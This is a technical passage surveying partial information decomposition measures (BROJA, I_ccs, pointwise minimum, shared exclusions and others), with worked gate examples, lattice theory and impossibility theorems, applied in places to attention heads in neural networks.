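The AND gate also illustrates a criticism of BROJA. Its inputs are independent, but the distribution that BROJA uses to determine the redundancy makes them identical. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2017), in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints*, write that BROJA can be seen as artificially correlating the sources and so overestimating redundancy.

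In one example system, the target is 0 half the time, and both sources are then 0. When the target is 1, each source is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the sources agree with probability p. Varying p changes how the sources relate to each other but not how either relates to the target. BROJA therefore gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and no unique information at every p. Only the synergy changes, from 0.689 bits at p = 0 to zero at p = 1, where the sources are identical.

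James and colleagues argue that the decomposition should change qualitatively at p = 1/2. Seeing a 0 from one source raises the probability that the target is 0 from 1/2 to 2/3, which doubles the odds. Two independent pieces of evidence of this strength would double the odds twice, raising the probability to 4/5. The actual probability after two zeros is 2/(2 + p), which equals 4/5 only at p = 1/2. James and colleagues interpret the higher probability when p is below 1/2 as synergy, and the lower probability when p is above 1/2 as extra redundancy. BROJA's redundancy does not reflect this change.

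A defender of BROJA can reply that someone who sees only one source is in the same position at every p. The benefit of seeing both sources does change with p, and BROJA counts that benefit as synergy. The minimising distribution is used to find a bound, which doesn't require the data to resemble it. James and colleagues say that their criticism depends on how one views the roles of sources and target.

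The decision setting, in which one person acts alone, may also be too narrow. James and colleagues cite a game-theoretic argument that two sources with identical relations to the target can still have unique information. In a simple contest, two players each see a different source that matches a fair coin 80% of the time, and a player wins by guessing the coin correctly when the other guesses wrong. If their errors are independent, each wins 16% of the rounds. If their errors always coincide, nobody wins. BROJA gives 0.278 bits of redundancy and no unique information in both cases, because a person deciding alone could use either source equally well. The synergy is 0.182 bits with independent errors and zero with coinciding ones.

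One answer is that the prize depends on the opponent's guess as well as the coin, so the contest does not isolate information about the coin. For a network, the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. BROJA's zero is informative if she wants to know whether one head could replace another once later layers are retrained to read it. The redundancy and unique terms do not show, however, whether the heads make separate errors, so that combining them improves the prediction. That benefit appears as synergy, even though the example contains nothing like the interaction in XOR.

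*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) also criticises Griffith and Koch's synergy measure because adding one variable to the target can increase it by an arbitrarily large amount. A synergy value may therefore depend heavily on how much detail the researcher includes in the target.

BROJA gives a full decomposition only for two sources. With three, the lattice of Williams and Beer has 18 terms, and Bertschinger and colleagues report that their redundancy measure cannot give non-negative values for all of them. Griffith and Koch's union information works for any number of sources but gives only the total synergy. BROJA can still compare a single neuron with the rest of its layer if the rest is merged into one source. Adding more neurons to that source can only lower the single neuron's unique information or leave it unchanged. Unlike MMI, BROJA does not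 force this unique information to zero just because the rest of the layer has more information.

### Dependency constraints and Gaussian channels

James and colleagues proposed a measure, I_dep, that takes the correlation between the sources into account. It considers the three pairwise relations S1–S2, S1–T and S2–T. For any selection of these, one constructs the distribution with the highest entropy that preserves the selected relations, so that it contains no further structure. The unique information of S1 is the smallest increase in the joint information when one adds the relation S1–T to a selection that lacks it. For the AND gate the four possible increases are:

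| Relations already present | Increase from adding S1–T |
|---|---|
| None | 0.311 |
| S1–S2 | 0.311 |
| S2–T | 0.230 |
| S1–S2 and S2–T | 0.5 |

The smallest is 0.230 bits, which leaves 0.082 bits of redundancy and 0.270 bits of synergy. I_dep thus assigns unique information to both inputs, even though they are equally useful in every decision problem. With two sources, it is non-negative and has the identity property, so it agrees with BROJA on the two-bit copy. James and colleagues concede that its values are hard to interpret operationally and that it cannot by itself complete a decomposition with three or more sources. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) extends I_dep to integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which decomposes the information that the past of two components provides about their joint future.

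BROJA reduces to MMI when a Gaussian target is a single number, but not in general when the target has several dimensions. For example, if the target has two independent coordinates and each source is a noisy measurement of a different one, no channel can produce either source from the other, and both have unique information. In *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians* (2021), Venkatesh and Schamberg developed a measure for Gaussian vectors based on the Blackwell order. Instead of testing whether a channel can produce one source from the other, they measure deficiency, the mismatch that remains after the best attempt to imitate one source from the other. They limit the search to linear channels with Gaussian noise, which makes it feasible for vectors with many dimensions. Any method of this kind can fail on activations that are far from Gaussian. In the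 XOR system, for example, all the correlations are zero, so the sources have no information about the target in a Gaussian model fitted to the data, and the method misses the whole bit of synergy.

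## Redundancy computed outcome by outcome

MMI and BROJA compare sources over a whole distribution, and I_min compares them at each value of the target. Three later measures assign a redundancy to each outcome, meaning one combination of values for the sources and the target, and then average over outcomes. If the sources are two attention heads and the target is a review's label, an outcome is both heads' activations on one review together with that review's label.

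### Pointwise mutual information

The pointwise mutual information between a source value s and a target value t compares the probability of t after seeing s with its probability before:

```
i(s;t) = log2( p(t|s) / p(t) )
```

Its average over all outcomes is the ordinary mutual information I(S;T), which is never negative. A single value is negative whenever the observation makes the true target value look less likely. I_min averages these values for each source before it compares the sources. In the AND gate, for example, a 1 at the first input contributes −0.585 bits when the output is 0. The four outcomes are equally likely:

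| S1 | S2 | T | From S1 | From S2 | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, call an observation s misinformative about an outcome t when its pointwise information i(s;t) is negative, and explain this through betting. A gambler receives a tip s and bets all her money at fair odds, dividing it among the horses in proportion to their probabilities given s. If horse t wins, her money grows by the factor p(t|s)/p(t), so i(s;t) is the number of times it doubles. A misleading tip costs her money in that race, but over many races the tips never lower her average rate of growth.

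Another of their examples shows why redundancy might need to be defined for each outcome. Suppose a coin decides which of two heads outputs the label of a review, while the other head outputs 0, a value unrelated to the label. On every review, one head provides 1 bit about the label and the other provides none, so the two never provide the same information. But both heads have the same relation to the label, so BROJA cannot assign unique information to either. BROJA, I_min and the measure from Harder and colleagues all give half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy. The three pointwise measures instead give each head half a bit of unique information.

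BROJA's zero is correct for someone who can read only one head, but it does not show that the heads are informative on different reviews.

### Common change in surprisal

Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, starts from the co-information of a single outcome:

```
i(s1;t) + i(s2;t) − i(s1,s2;t)
```

This is the overlap between the changes in surprisal that the two sources cause. Its sign is ambiguous because misinformation reverses its meaning. If each source alone contributes −1 bit and the pair also contributes −1 bit, the overlap is −1 bit, even though the sources duplicate each other completely. Ince therefore counts the overlap as redundancy only if it has the same sign as the information from each source and from the pair, and otherwise sets the outcome's redundancy to zero. The average over outcomes is the measure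 I_ccs.

In the AND gate, only the outcome where both inputs are 0 passes this test, and its overlap is 0.415 + 0.415 − 0.415 = 0.415 bits. When the inputs differ, one raises the probability of the actual output and the other lowers it. When both are 1, each provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2, so the overlap is zero. Averaging over the four equally likely outcomes gives an I_ccs of 0.415/4, or 0.104 bits.

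The measure uses the highest-entropy distribution that preserves all three pairwise marginals, including the one between the sources, rather than using the joint probabilities in the data directly. For the AND gate, this is the actual distribution. For XOR, the three variables are independent under this distribution, so every term is zero and the whole bit is synergy.

Ince uses a game to defend including the relation between the sources. The system is the p = 0 case of the one that James and colleagues used against BROJA. Both sources are 0 if the target is 0, and exactly one is 1 if the target is 1. Alice sees one source, Bob sees the other, and each guesses that the target equals the value they see. Alice also sets the stake for each round without telling Bob. When she sees a 1, she knows that the target is 1 and that Bob has a 0 and will guess wrong, so she doubles the stake. Over many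 rounds she wins more than he does. I_ccs gives each source 0.311 bits of unique information, the amount that BROJA counts as redundancy. The game is less decisive than it looks, because Alice's advantage also depends on setting the stakes, and Bob would have the same advantage if he set them.

I_ccs can exceed the information that one of the sources provides about the target. In another of Ince's examples, S1 always matches the target and S2 matches it 90% of the time. S2 provides 0.61 bits of information about the target, but the redundancy is 0.77 bits, which leaves S2 with −0.16 bits of unique information. The redundancy comes from the cases in which both sources are right, and the negative unique information comes from those in which S2 is wrong.

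Finn and Lizier object that even a single outcome's overlap is redundancy minus synergy. I_ccs counts all of a positive overlap as redundancy, which is valid only if the outcome contains no synergy.

### Informative and misinformative parts

To avoid comparing positive with negative values, Finn and Lizier split pointwise information into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

```
i(s;t) = log2( 1/p(s) ) − log2( 1/p(s|t) )
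```

Seeing s rules out every outcome in which the source has another value. The first part, the specificity, measures how much probability this rules out, which is more when s is rarer. Some of the excluded outcomes had the true target value, and the second part, the ambiguity, measures the probability lost with them. The pointwise minimum measure defines the redundancy of an outcome as the smaller of the two specificities minus the smaller of the two ambiguities.

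In the AND gate, each input value has a probability of 1/2, so the smaller specificity is always 1 bit. When the output is 0, at least one input is 0. An input of 0 has a probability of 2/3 given that output, so its ambiguity is 0.585 bits and the redundancy is 1 − 0.585 = 0.415 bits. When the output is 1, both inputs must be 1, so there is no ambiguity and the redundancy is 1 bit.

```
Red  = 3/4 · 0.415 + 1/4 · 1 = 0.561
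Unq1 = Unq2 = 0.311 − 0.561 = −0.25
Syn  = 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + 0.561 = 0.75
```

Each input thus shares more information than it provides.

In the two-bit copy, each source has a specificity of 1 bit and no ambiguity, so the redundancy is 1 bit, the same value that made critics reject I_min. Finn and Lizier defend this value with a race among four equally likely horses. One tip reveals the colour of the winning horse and another the sex of its jockey. Either tip rules out two horses and doubles the gambler's money. Her payout doesn't depend on which losing horses the tip ruled out, so Finn and Lizier regard the two tips as the same information.

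The betting argument thus sets aside the objection from Harder and colleagues. If the target is a language model's next token, the pointwise minimum likewise ignores which wrong tokens each head rules out. That may suit a study of how much probability the right token receives, but it hides cases where the heads rule out different wrong tokens.

Both measures also have versions for continuous variables. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) includes them in a comparison on Gaussian data, with densities in place of probabilities.

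### Shared exclusions

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, define the redundancy of an outcome as the information in one statement: "S1 has the value s1, or S2 has the value s2, or both." Anyone who knows either value can confirm the statement, so it contains nothing that only one source could supply. Conversely, a conclusion that follows from s1 alone and also from s2 alone follows from the statement. The redundancy at one outcome is

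```
log2( P(t | s1 or s2) / P(t) )
```

and its average over all outcomes is Red. The name refers to the possibilities that the statement rules out, which are those that both observations rule out.

Take the XOR outcome in which both sources are 1 and the output is 0. The statement "S1 is 1 or S2 is 1" excludes only the case of two zeros. Three equally likely cases remain, and the output is 0 in just one of them. The probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The other three outcomes give the same value by symmetry, so

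```
Red  = log2( (1/3) / (1/2) ) = −0.585
Unq1 = Unq2 = 0 − (−0.585) = 0.585
Syn  = 1 − 0 − 0 + (−0.585) = 0.415
```

In the AND gate, if both inputs are 0, the statement leaves three cases, all with an output of 0, so the probability of the true output rises from 3/4 to 1. If one input is 0 and the other is 1, only two of the three remaining cases have an output of 0, so the probability falls from 3/4 to 2/3. If both inputs are 1, the probability of the true output rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

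```
inputs 0,0:         log2( 1 / (3/4) )     =  0.415
inputs 0,1 or 1,0:  log2( (2/3) / (3/4) ) = −0.170
inputs 1,1:         log2( (1/3) / (1/4) ) =  0.415

Red  = ( 0.415 − 0.170 − 0.170 + 0.415 ) / 4 = 0.123
Unq1 = Unq2 = 0.311 − 0.123 = 0.189
Syn  = 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + 0.123 = 0.311
```

(The last digits reflect rounding.) In the two-bit copy, the statement always leaves three of the four target values, so the true one rises from 1/4 to 1/3:

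```
Red  = log2( (1/3) / (1/4) ) = 0.415
Unq1 = Unq2 = 1 − 0.415 = 0.585
Syn  = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0.415 = 0.415
```

This fits the argument from relabeling, which supported some redundancy but less than a full bit.

The three pointwise measures agree on only one of the AND gate's outcomes, the one with two zeros:

| S1 | S2 | T | I_ccs | Pointwise minimum | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
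| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.170 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.170 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Average | | | 0.104 | 0.561 | 0.123 |

### What a negative atom means

Defenders of negative atoms interpret them as misinformation. Makkeh and colleagues apply this reading to XOR, where someone who learns only that at least one source is 1 would bet on an output of 1, at odds of two to one, and would lose if both are 1. They also show that the informative and misinformative parts of every atom are non-negative when computed separately. For XOR, the redundancy is 0.415 bits of information minus 1 bit of misinformation.

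The average is negative because it includes only statements whose halves are both true. Suppose the same person also received statements with one false half, such as "S1 is 1 or S2 is 0" when both sources are 1. The person would then guess correctly in eight of the twelve possible combinations of outcome and statement, and the average information would be positive. The figure of −0.585 bits is therefore an average over only some of the messages, not the receiver's average gain over all of them.

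Negative atoms are a weakness for anyone who thinks of information as something a channel delivers. Liardi and colleagues explain that researchers have long wanted non-negative atoms because they have a clear interpretation, for instance in terms of information transmission. A receiver who knows the probabilities can ignore a useless message, so no channel delivers less than zero bits on average. On this view, a negative amount of shared information has no meaning in terms of communication.

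Negative atoms also cause a practical problem, because they can produce redundancy and synergy when one source is useless. If the target copies S1 and S2 is an unrelated coin, non-negative atoms require the redundancy to be zero. Shared exclusions gives 0.415 bits of redundancy, −0.415 bits of unique information for the coin and 0.415 bits of synergy. The pointwise minimum gives 1, −1 and 1. I_ccs avoids the problem in this example because the coin never changes how surprising the target is. With either of the other two measures, an analyst could conclude that a head with random output shares information with a useful one, unless she also checked the random head's own mutual information with the target.

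Nor do the measures agree on how much misinformation a source has. Finn and Lizier consider a target that S1 always matches and S2 matches three times in four:

| Measure | Redundancy | Unique to S1 | Unique to S2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0 | 0 |
| I_ccs | 0.439 | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pointwise minimum | 1 | 0 | −0.811 | 0.811 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.557 | 0.443 | −0.368 | 0.368 |

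S2 adds nothing once S1 is known, so S2's unique information and the synergy must sum to zero. The positive synergy in the last three rows only cancels S2's negative unique information. Reporting the synergy alone would suggest that the sources work together, when S2 is just less accurate than S1.

Despite these difficulties, the pointwise minimum and shared exclusions have the advantage of satisfying a chain rule over targets. The redundancy about a pair of variables equals the redundancy about one of them plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known. BROJA violates this rule in the two-bit copy, where the target can be described as two bits or, equivalently, as the first bit and the XOR of both. BROJA gives zero redundancy about the XOR. Once the XOR is known, each source reveals the first bit, which adds 1 bit of redundancy. The sum is 1 bit, but BROJA gives zero for the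 whole target. Under shared exclusions, the two steps give −0.585 and 1 bit, and the negative value for the XOR brings the sum to the 0.415 bits calculated above.

Shared exclusions is also differentiable away from zero probabilities, because its formula contains no minimum or maximum, so we can calculate how each atom responds to a small change in the probabilities. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) chose it for this reason in *A general framework for interpretable neural learning*, where they trained artificial neurons by gradient ascent. Being differentiable is not evidence that its values capture shared information better than BROJA's.

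### Three gates under five definitions

Each gate's five rows use the same probabilities, so any differences between those rows come from the definition of redundancy.

| Gate | Measure | Redundancy | Unique, each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | I_min | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | BROJA | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | I_ccs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | Pointwise minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | Shared exclusions | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
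| AND | I_min | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | I_ccs | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| AND | Pointwise minimum | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| AND | Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| Two-bit copy | I_min | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-bit copy | BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-bit copy | I_ccs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-bit copy | Pointwise minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-bit copy | Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

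A negative co-information guarantees a minimum amount of synergy only when the measure has no negative atoms. XOR has a co-information of −1 bit, so its synergy must be at least 1 bit under such a measure, but shared exclusions allows negative atoms and gives it only 0.415 bits. Synergy values from studies that use different measures are therefore not comparable, even for the same network and data.

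## Three or more components, and properties that no measure can combine

Three components can share information in more ways than two can. Suppose one attention head tracks whether a review contains "good" or "bad", a second tracks whether "not" comes before that word, and a third outputs the review's verdict. The verdict can be read from the third head alone or from the first two together, but not from either of those two alone. Williams and Beer's lattice has a separate atom for information that one head shares with a pair of heads, which none of the four atoms for two sources describes.

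### The redundancy lattice

Three sources form seven groups: each source alone, each pair, and all three together. With more than two sources, a redundancy function takes a collection of groups and returns the information about the target that every group in the collection provides. The collection {3}{12}, for example, consists of source 3 and the pair of sources 1 and 2.

Seven groups can form 127 collections, but most are superfluous. Anyone who has sources 1 and 2 also has source 1, so the information that {1} and {12} both provide is simply what {1} provides. It is therefore enough to consider collections in which no group contains another, and there are 18 of these:

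```
                  {123}
        {12}      {13}      {23}
    {12}{13}    {12}{23}    {13}{23}
   {1}    {2}    {3}    {12}{13}{23}
    {1}{23}     {2}{13}     {3}{12}
     {1}{2}      {1}{3}      {2}{3}
               {1}{2}{3}
```

One collection lies below another if each group in the upper collection contains a group from the lower one. For example, {1}{3} lies below {3}{12}, because {3} contains {3} and {12} contains {1}. Source 3 and the pair {12} therefore each provide any information that sources 1 and 3 each provide alone. Some collections are not comparable. For example, neither {1} nor {12}{13}{23} lies below the other, because {23} doesn't contain {1} and {1} doesn't contain any of the pairs.

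Williams and Beer require the redundancy function to satisfy three axioms. The order of the groups must not matter (symmetry). The redundancy of a single group must equal its mutual information with the target (self-redundancy). Adding a group must never raise the redundancy, and must leave it unchanged if the new group contains a group already in the collection (monotonicity).

The redundancy of a collection includes everything below it in the lattice. To find the atom, which is the part that appears first at that collection, one subtracts all the atoms below:

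```
atom(α) = Red(α) − sum of atom(β) over all collections β below α
```

This procedure is called Möbius inversion. It starts at the bottom and works upward:

```
atom({1}{2}{3}) = Red({1}{2}{3})
atom({1}{3})    = Red({1}{3}) − atom({1}{2}{3})
atom({2}{3})    = Red({2}{3}) − atom({1}{2}{3})
atom({3}{12})   = Red({3}{12}) − atom({1}{2}{3}) − atom({1}{3}) − atom({2}{3})
```

With two sources it gives the subtractions used in the earlier sections. In the review example, let the sentiment word and the presence of "not" be independent fair bits. Neither of the first two heads alone provides any information about the verdict, so the first three lines are zero if the atoms are non-negative. The third head determines the verdict, and so do the first two heads together, so Red({3}{12}) is 1 bit, and all of it belongs to the atom {3}{12}.

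Matthias and colleagues reach the same atoms without starting from redundancy. They identify each atom by which groups of sources contain that piece of information. The full set of sources always contains it, and a larger group contains whatever a smaller group within it contains. For three sources, exactly 18 collections of groups satisfy these rules.

### How fast the atoms multiply

The number of atoms for n sources is the nth Dedekind number minus two. Ordinary mutual information supplies one equation for each group of sources, so the number of equations grows much more slowly than the number of atoms.

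| Sources | Atoms | Equations | Values that the definition must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 | 151 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 | 7,548 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 | 7,828,289 |

With two sources, the redundancy function supplies only one value. With four, it determines 151 of the 166 values, so the result depends far more on the choice of definition. Seven sources have about 2.4 trillion atoms, and storing one number for each would take roughly 19 terabytes. Few researchers could interpret even the 7,579 atoms for five neurons. Studies of whole layers therefore merge neurons into a few groups or use summary measures that add up many atoms.

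### Three bits where only two exist

Some properties that a measure can satisfy together for two sources also become incompatible when there are three. The standard example is the XOR source copy, in which two sources are independent fair bits, the third is their XOR, and the target contains all three.

| S1 | S2 | S3 | T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 | 1/4 |
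| 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 | 1/4 |

Matthias and colleagues prove that no decomposition can have all three of the following properties:

- No atom is negative.
- Two independent sources have no redundancy about a target that consists of exactly those two sources. This is the independent identity property, which limits the identity property to independent sources.
- Relabelling the values of a variable leaves the atoms unchanged.

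The proof begins with pairs of sources. Any two of the three sources are independent and together determine the third, so the target is equivalent to any pair under relabelling. For example, the target value 011 relabels the pair 01. The independent identity property therefore makes the redundancy of every pair zero.

Now add up the information from the single sources. Each provides 1 bit about the target, which makes 3 bits, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy. The difference in terms of atoms is

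```
I(S1;T) + I(S2;T) + I(S3;T) − I(S1,S2,S3;T)  =  3 − 2  =  1

  =  atom({1}{2}) + atom({1}{3}) + atom({2}{3}) + 2 · atom({1}{2}{3})
     − (all atoms that no single source provides)
```

Atoms that exactly one source provides cancel, because they appear once in the sum and once in the joint information. If no atom is negative, the right-hand side can equal 1 only if at least one of the four atoms with a plus sign is positive. Each of these four is part of the redundancy of some pair, so at least one pair has positive redundancy, which contradicts the first step.

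Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues published the original version of this theorem in 2014, with stronger assumptions. They required a more general identity property and monotonicity, which already follows from non-negative atoms. They also used relabelling without stating it, and they claimed the result for three or more sources but proved it only for three. Matthias and colleagues prove the general case and show that any two of the three properties can hold together, so giving up one is enough.

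The atoms differ greatly depending on the choice. The next table compares three decompositions of the XOR source copy. The middle column assumes that no pair has redundancy.

| Atom | I_min and MMI | No pairwise redundancy | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3}, each | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12}, each | 0 | 1 | 0.170 |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | −1 | 0.245 |
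| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

I_min and MMI treat the three sources as copies of one bit because each provides the same amount of information. In the middle column, source 1 shares its bit with the pair {23}, which determines that bit, and the same holds for the other two sources. These shared bits add up to 3, so the atom for the three pairs must be −1 to bring the total to 2.

Shared exclusions assigns every pair of sources 0.415 bits of redundancy, as it does for the two-bit copy. It assigns zero to all three sources together, because any two rows of the system agree in one source. The statement that at least one source has its observed value is therefore true in every row and excludes nothing. All the atoms are non-negative here, so shared exclusions violates only the independent identity property in this system.

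Liardi and colleagues suggest that the conflict comes from redundancy that exists only among three variables. In such cases, no source provides information about another, yet any source is superfluous once the other two are known. They cite Rauh's description of this as 1 bit of redundant information that is not shared, for which the lattice has no suitable atom. This structure cannot occur with two sources, and BROJA satisfies all three properties in that case. Comparing heads two at a time therefore avoids the conflict, but it misses any dependence that appears only among three.

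### One order gives zero, the other gives one

Under the chain rule for targets, one can add up redundancy one part of the target at a time. BROJA breaks this rule, and Matthias and colleagues show that, even with two sources, every non-negative decomposition must either break it or let the order of the target's components affect the result.

Let the sources X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let the target be the pair (X1, X1 XOR X2). In the review example, X1 is the sentiment word, X2 is whether "not" is present, and the target is the word and the verdict.

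If we take X1 first, the two sources share no information about it, because the second source is independent of X1. Given X1, the first source is constant, so the sources share no information about the XOR either. The redundancy is therefore 0 + 0 = 0 bits.

The calculation can also start with the XOR. Neither source alone provides any information about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once the XOR is given, however, each source determines X1. If the verdict is negative, "bad" implies that "not" is absent and "good" implies that it is present, so either head reveals whether "not" is present. The two heads share this whole bit, and the total redundancy is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

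| Information about the target | X1 first | XOR first |
|---|---|---|
| From source 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| From source 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| From both together | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Redundancy | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Mutual information gives the same total whichever part of the target is taken first, but redundancy does not. Liardi and colleagues explain that redundancy depends on how the sources relate to each other, which can change when part of the target is fixed. Here, fixing part of the target turns two independent sources into perfect copies of each other.

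The proof uses only two consequences of non-negativity: a source with no information about the target shares none with another source, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. It also assumes that swapping the target's components makes no difference. Liardi and colleagues prove a similar theorem from the chain rule and Williams and Beer's three axioms. They do not list the swap as an assumption, because they treat the joint target as a single variable.

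The swap matters because Matthias and colleagues apply I_min to one target component at a time to construct a non-negative decomposition that obeys the chain rule. If X1 comes first, each source gets 1 bit of unique information, as BROJA assigns for the two-bit copy. If the XOR comes first, the result is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, as I_min assigns for the two-bit copy. A researcher using this decomposition could reverse her conclusion about two heads by listing the neurons of a later layer in a different order.

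Finn and Lizier had proved an earlier version that also assumed the identity property, and they attributed the conflict to that property. Dropping it does not remove the conflict, because non-negative atoms and the chain rule together imply it. When the target is a copy of both sources, the chain rule splits the redundancy into a part about S1 and a part about S2 given S1. The first part must be I(S1;S2), because S1 determines itself completely. The second is zero, because S1 provides no further information about S2 once S1 is given. The total is I(S1;S2), as the identity property requires.

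Allowing negative atoms is not enough to satisfy the chain rule either. I_ccs has negative atoms but still violates the rule because it meets both elementary conditions. Shared exclusions and the pointwise minimum obey the rule because they allow a source with no information about the target to have redundant information with another source. Their odd results for an irrelevant coin, where a useless source has positive redundancy with a useful one, are therefore connected to their obeying the chain rule. No small correction to either formula could remove every such result and still keep the rule.

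The conflict affects any study whose target has several parts, such as the joint next state of two components. The redundancy about the whole state does not generally equal the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy that remains about the other. Results obtained one component at a time may depend on the order in which the components are taken and cannot simply be added.

Both theorems concern measures that must work for every discrete distribution. They leave open whether all the properties could hold together on a restricted class of distributions, or for continuous variables only. Starting from synergy instead of redundancy does not avoid the conflicts, because Matthias and colleagues prove equivalent versions for other starting points.

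### Nineteen measures and some twenty properties

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about twenty properties from the literature, with a proof or a counterexample for each combination. Their results for three widely used measures include the following:

| Property | BROJA | MMI | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a source never raises redundancy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-negative atoms with two sources | Yes | Yes | No |
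| Non-negative atoms with three or more | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Independent identity property | Yes | No | No |
| Zero unique information exactly when the other source is at least as good for every decision | Yes | No | No |
| Redundancies of independent systems add up | Yes | No | No |
| More detail in the target never lowers redundancy | No | Yes | No |
| Chain rule for targets | No | No | Yes |
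| Continuous in the probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differentiable in the probabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Unchanged by relabelling | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two-bit copy shows that MMI redundancy does not add up over independent systems. It can be split into two unrelated systems, each with one source that copies a bit and another that is constant. MMI redundancy is zero for each system but 1 bit for their combination. If two heads each handle a separate feature, MMI redundancy can therefore be positive simply because the researcher put both features into one target.

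BROJA satisfies 16 of the properties, more than any other measure, and I_ccs satisfies the fewest, with five. MMI satisfies 14, and shared exclusions satisfies seven. These totals are a poor way to rank the measures because many of the properties imply one another. Liardi and colleagues find that about a quarter of the properties capture the main differences between the measures.

In the table, only I_min, MMI and I_RDR, a recent measure based on decision problems, have non-negative atoms for three or more sources. All three must fail the independent identity property, because the XOR source copy shows that no measure can have both properties if it is unchanged by relabelling, as all 19 are.

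To see which properties might coexist, Liardi and colleagues entered the known theorems into Z3, an automatic theorem prover that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true. They then looked for sets to which no further property could be added without a contradiction:

| Setting | Properties given up | Properties kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources, with Williams and Beer's axioms | Chain rule | 19 |
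| Three or more, with the axioms | Chain rule, non-negative atoms for three or more sources | 18 |
| Three or more, with the axioms | Chain rule, strong symmetry, relabelling | 17 |
| Three or more, with the axioms | Chain rule, strong symmetry, both identity properties | 16 |
| Monotonicity dropped | Monotonicity, its stronger form, non-negative atoms | 17 |

Strong symmetry means that redundancy stays the same when the target trades places with a source. No existing measure has this property, yet it belongs to the set of 19 properties for two sources. The prover shows only that the known theorems do not rule out a combination of properties, not that some measure satisfies it. Since no existing measure has all the properties in any of these sets, Liardi and colleagues suspect that there are more incompatibilities to discover.

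### Giving something up

Most pointwise measures deal with the conflicts by allowing negative atoms. Matthias and colleagues consider this legitimate if a measure's proponents can interpret the negative values, for instance as misinformation. The −1 in the XOR source copy cancels a bit that the lattice counts three times instead of twice, but it has no obvious interpretation of this kind.

Dropping invariance under relabelling would let redundancy depend on what the target's values stand for. Chicharro, whose argument Liardi and colleagues summarise, favours this route because it preserves the intuition that a source that copies one part of the target shares nothing with one that copies another. The targets (S1, S2) and (S1, S2, S3) could then have different redundancies, even though the third bit is determined by the other two.

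Matthias and colleagues regard invariance under relabelling as the property they are least willing to give up. Information measures a reduction in uncertainty, and someone who is sure of tomorrow's temperature in Celsius is also sure of it in Fahrenheit. Without this invariance, adding a neuron to the target could change the redundancy between two heads, even if that neuron only computes a function of neurons already in the target.

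Another option is to abandon inclusion–exclusion, the rule for counting overlapping sets. For two sources it has the form

```
Red + Union = I(S1;T) + I(S2;T)
```

where the union information is what at least one source provides. If no pair in the XOR source copy has redundancy, the same rule for three sources gives a union of 3 bits, although the sources jointly provide only 2. Artemy Kolchinsky takes results of this kind as evidence against the rule. According to Liardi and colleagues, he defines redundancy and union information independently, so the excess no longer forces any atom to be negative.

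With Kolchinsky's redundancy, the parts no longer have to sum to the mutual information. Matthias and colleagues object that the terms "redundancy" and "unique information" then lose their meaning. Information in S1 about the target is either also in S2 or not, so redundancy and unique information must sum to I(S1;T). If they do not, at least one of them does not measure what its name suggests. Kolchinsky's redundancy can still be useful to someone who wants only that quantity and not a complete decomposition.

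### Replacing the lattice

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that the problem is the lattice itself. For the special case in which the target consists of all three sources, they keep the ten atoms whose collections contain at least one single source and correct how these are summed. In their scheme, the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} always have the same value, and the total counts only two of the three. The XOR source copy then has the correct total of 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

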